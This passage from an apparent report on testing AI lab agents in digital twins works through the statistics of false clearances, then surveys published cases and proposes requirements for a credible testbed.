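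There is also a limit to how much extra simulated runs can reduce the variance. With N additional runs, ρ² in the ideal formula becomes ρ²N/(n + N). For 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.9, 600 extra runs leave 26% of the variance, and an infinite number would leave 19%. Simulated runs also take longer with a language-model agent than with most software. At 19 seconds per mixture, Qin and colleagues' agent would need about 15 minutes for a 48-round campaign even if the twin responded instantly.

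*Sim2Val* (2025) found correlations above 0.9 between an autonomous car's real drives and a simulator's reconstructions of those drives from recordings. Using the simulator cut the variance by up to 82.9%, and in one case 138 pairs of real and simulated drives were as informative as 807 real drives alone. A laboratory twin would have a harder task, because it has to predict a run that has not yet taken place.

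### How many physical runs a clearance needs

Suppose the twin passes a set of runs and all of them succeed in the laboratory. If the true false clearance risk is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs passed by the twin and repeated in the laboratory | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
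|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These are one-sided 95% limits. Thirty runs without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of one in eleven. The table also shows why a few dozen demonstrations are too few to call a twin safe with respect to rare, serious accidents.

The limits assume that the runs are independent, but runs on the same day with the same dyes usually are not. Suppose the assessor does 60 runs in six batches of ten, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard approximation, the 60 runs provide about as much information as 60/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 32, independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to about 9%. Spreading the runs over more days, reagent lots and operators costs little and makes each run more informative.

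Comparing agents takes still more runs. An assessor needs about 200 physical runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. A twin whose results correlate highly with the laboratory's would be most valuable here, since it could reduce that number considerably.

### What laboratories have tested so far

A short search of recent papers found no study that pairs many agent runs in a laboratory twin with the same runs on real equipment. One may exist, but such work is uncommon. Li and colleagues write in their survey that whether a simulated pass transfers to the physical world "is rarely measured". Assessors cannot reset live hardware or copy it at scale, so *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tests agents on virtual instruments that mostly interpolate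 recorded measurements. The agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from single cases and small demonstrations. *BioAgent-World* (2026) reports that sequences of laboratory skills arranged in simulation transferred directly to a real robot. In *Self-Building Labs*, movements carrying a plate between machines often worked on the real robot without changes. Gripping and inserting a plate to within a millimetre did not transfer reliably, and the agent had to refine these actions using cameras and force sensors. Some devices also failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell failure from success. These results suggest where false clearances are likely, but the paper does not count them.

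*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from electronics. An agent built a twin of a workbench, designed a circuit board that filters out mains hum, and rehearsed the whole job in the twin before making the board. The rehearsal revealed five defects. For example, the planned test would have rejected a correct board, and the printer would have drawn its starting pattern of conductive ink across the circuit. The physical run then took 2 hours and 39 minutes with no human action, and the board reduced the hum by 50.6 decibels, well above the required 40. The agent still had to resolve faults on the bench during the run. The case shows that rehearsal can find real problems, but a single run is almost no evidence of how often a clean rehearsal leads to success.

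AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), illustrates how easily readers can mistake accepted instructions for completed experiments. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLabs*, built a team of agents that turns a written request into a file for Big Kahuna, a large commercial liquid-handling robot. They tested it on five experiments, from preparing eight calibration samples to a timed synthesis across several plates. In PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a news release, the lead author reports success "in every instance", which refers to translating descriptions into robot steps. For the procedures that an expert had helped to refine, the paper supports the following:

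| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot's software loads the file | 5 of 5 |
| The procedure runs in a simulation mode in which the arms do not move | 5 of 5 |
| The physical robot completes the experiment | 2 (the two simplest) |
| Someone measures what the vials contain | No measurements given |

The paper reports physical attempts at only two of the five experiments, so the third row does not give a success rate of two in five or show that the other three would have failed. The expert had overlooked several mistakes, including missing stirring commands in the third experiment and stirring rates assigned to the wrong plates in the fourth. The simulation mode's acceptance of the procedures from this exercise therefore calls for caution. It checks whether the instructions are valid for the machine, and a procedure without stirring is valid. If the unstirred mixtures reacted unevenly on the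 real robot, that acceptance would be a false clearance.

VERID, the software that Google's agents used for dye experiments, could supply better data with little extra work. Delley and colleagues' robot executes only blocks of commands that have passed in the twin, so the laboratory only has to add an independent check of each executed block's outcome. The serial dilution that left dye at the bottom of the wells would count as one false clearance, meaning a block that passed in the twin but failed in the laboratory. Nobody has published the total number of blocks and failures, which is needed to calculate how often this happens. Routine records would not reveal false alarms, because the robot never executes a block that the twin rejects.

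### A specification for a credible testbed

A laboratory that wants to make claims about agents from a twin could build its testbed around six requirements.

1. **Harmless tasks.** Food dyes, water and textbook colour changes let the assessor carry out failing runs as well as successful ones. The tasks should vary in difficulty, so that agents fail some of them for reasons a twin could predict.

2. **A declared scope.** Before testing, the assessor states which claim from the earlier table of four the twin will support, and for which equipment, liquids, volumes, temperatures and software versions.

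3. **Paired anchor runs.** The assessor repeats a random sample of the twin's runs in the laboratory, including some that the twin rejected. It is best to draw the sample after the agent has finished in the twin, so that nobody can tune the twin or the agent for particular tasks. An assessor who wants extra runs near the edges of the validated range can add them, but has to analyse them separately or adjust for their higher share.

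4. **Hidden faults.** The same faults appear in the twin and the laboratory, and the agent does not know which runs contain them. Someone could dilute a dye by 20% without changing its label, or set one tip position to deliver too little. If agents find a fault easily in the twin but miss it in the laboratory, the simulated fault is too obvious.

5. **Abstention outside the validated range.** The twin gives no verdict when an agent leaves the tested conditions. Such runs need their own line in the results because they are likely to be harder than average. Suppose the twin passes 70 of 100 runs, rejects 10 and abstains on 20. If 5% of the passes and half of the abstentions would fail in the laboratory, the failure rate for those 90 runs is 15%, three times the rate among the passes alone.

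6. **Revalidation for new agents.** A new model, set of instructions or tool can lead an agent to conditions that earlier agents never tried. The assessor can first compare the new agent's volumes, temperatures and sequences of actions with those in earlier anchor runs. If they are similar, a small new set of anchor runs may be enough to look for large changes in the false clearance risk. If they differ, the assessor needs a full set. Anchor runs that the modeller has used to repair the twin no longer count.

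The published results should give the counts behind every percentage, including abstentions, discarded runs and the number of separate days. A reader can then calculate the upper limits and see whether one bad batch caused most of the failures.

### Does this cost as much as physical testing?

When testing one agent on one quick task, an assessor who would need 60 physical runs to trust the twin can simply judge the agent by those runs. A dye-matching task of ten mixtures takes about 45 minutes on Qin and colleagues' robot, so 60 runs take about 45 hours. With a correlation of 0.54, even an ideal use of the twin would make those 60 runs only as informative as about 84. Saving 24 short runs, or 18 hours of robot time, would not justify building and maintaining a twin.

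The balance changes when there are many agents. Testing ten agents with 60 runs each would take 600 runs, or about 19 days of continuous work. Doing 60 runs for the first agent and 20 for each of the other nine would take 240 runs, or seven and a half days. However, 20 runs without a failure, taken alone, put the upper limit on an agent's failure rate at about 14%. Any stronger claim about the later agents assumes that the twin's errors are much the same for them as for the first. Twenty runs would reveal a large difference in those errors but could miss a moderate one.

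A laboratory that already sends every protocol through a twin, as VERID does, collects paired results from the twin and the physical run during its normal work. It only has to add the independent measurements, the hidden faults and physical runs of a few protocols that the twin rejected. For busy laboratories, this answers much of the objection to extra physical runs, although routine work may cover a narrower range of tasks than a test of agents should.

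The twin can also run tests that would be impractical on the robot, such as repeating a rare fault a thousand times or letting an agent crash an arm that would take months of work to replace. Qiu and colleagues, who built ChemWorld, also say that samples, instrument access and turnaround time limit repetition under closely matched conditions in physical laboratories.

The amount of physical testing a laboratory has to pay for also depends on how it uses the twin's results. If the twin only screens out weak agents before a physical test, a modest set of anchor runs is enough. If passing in the twin is the last check before an unattended run on expensive equipment, the laboratory should expect to pay for hundreds of physical runs, or have a person supervise the agent's first runs instead.
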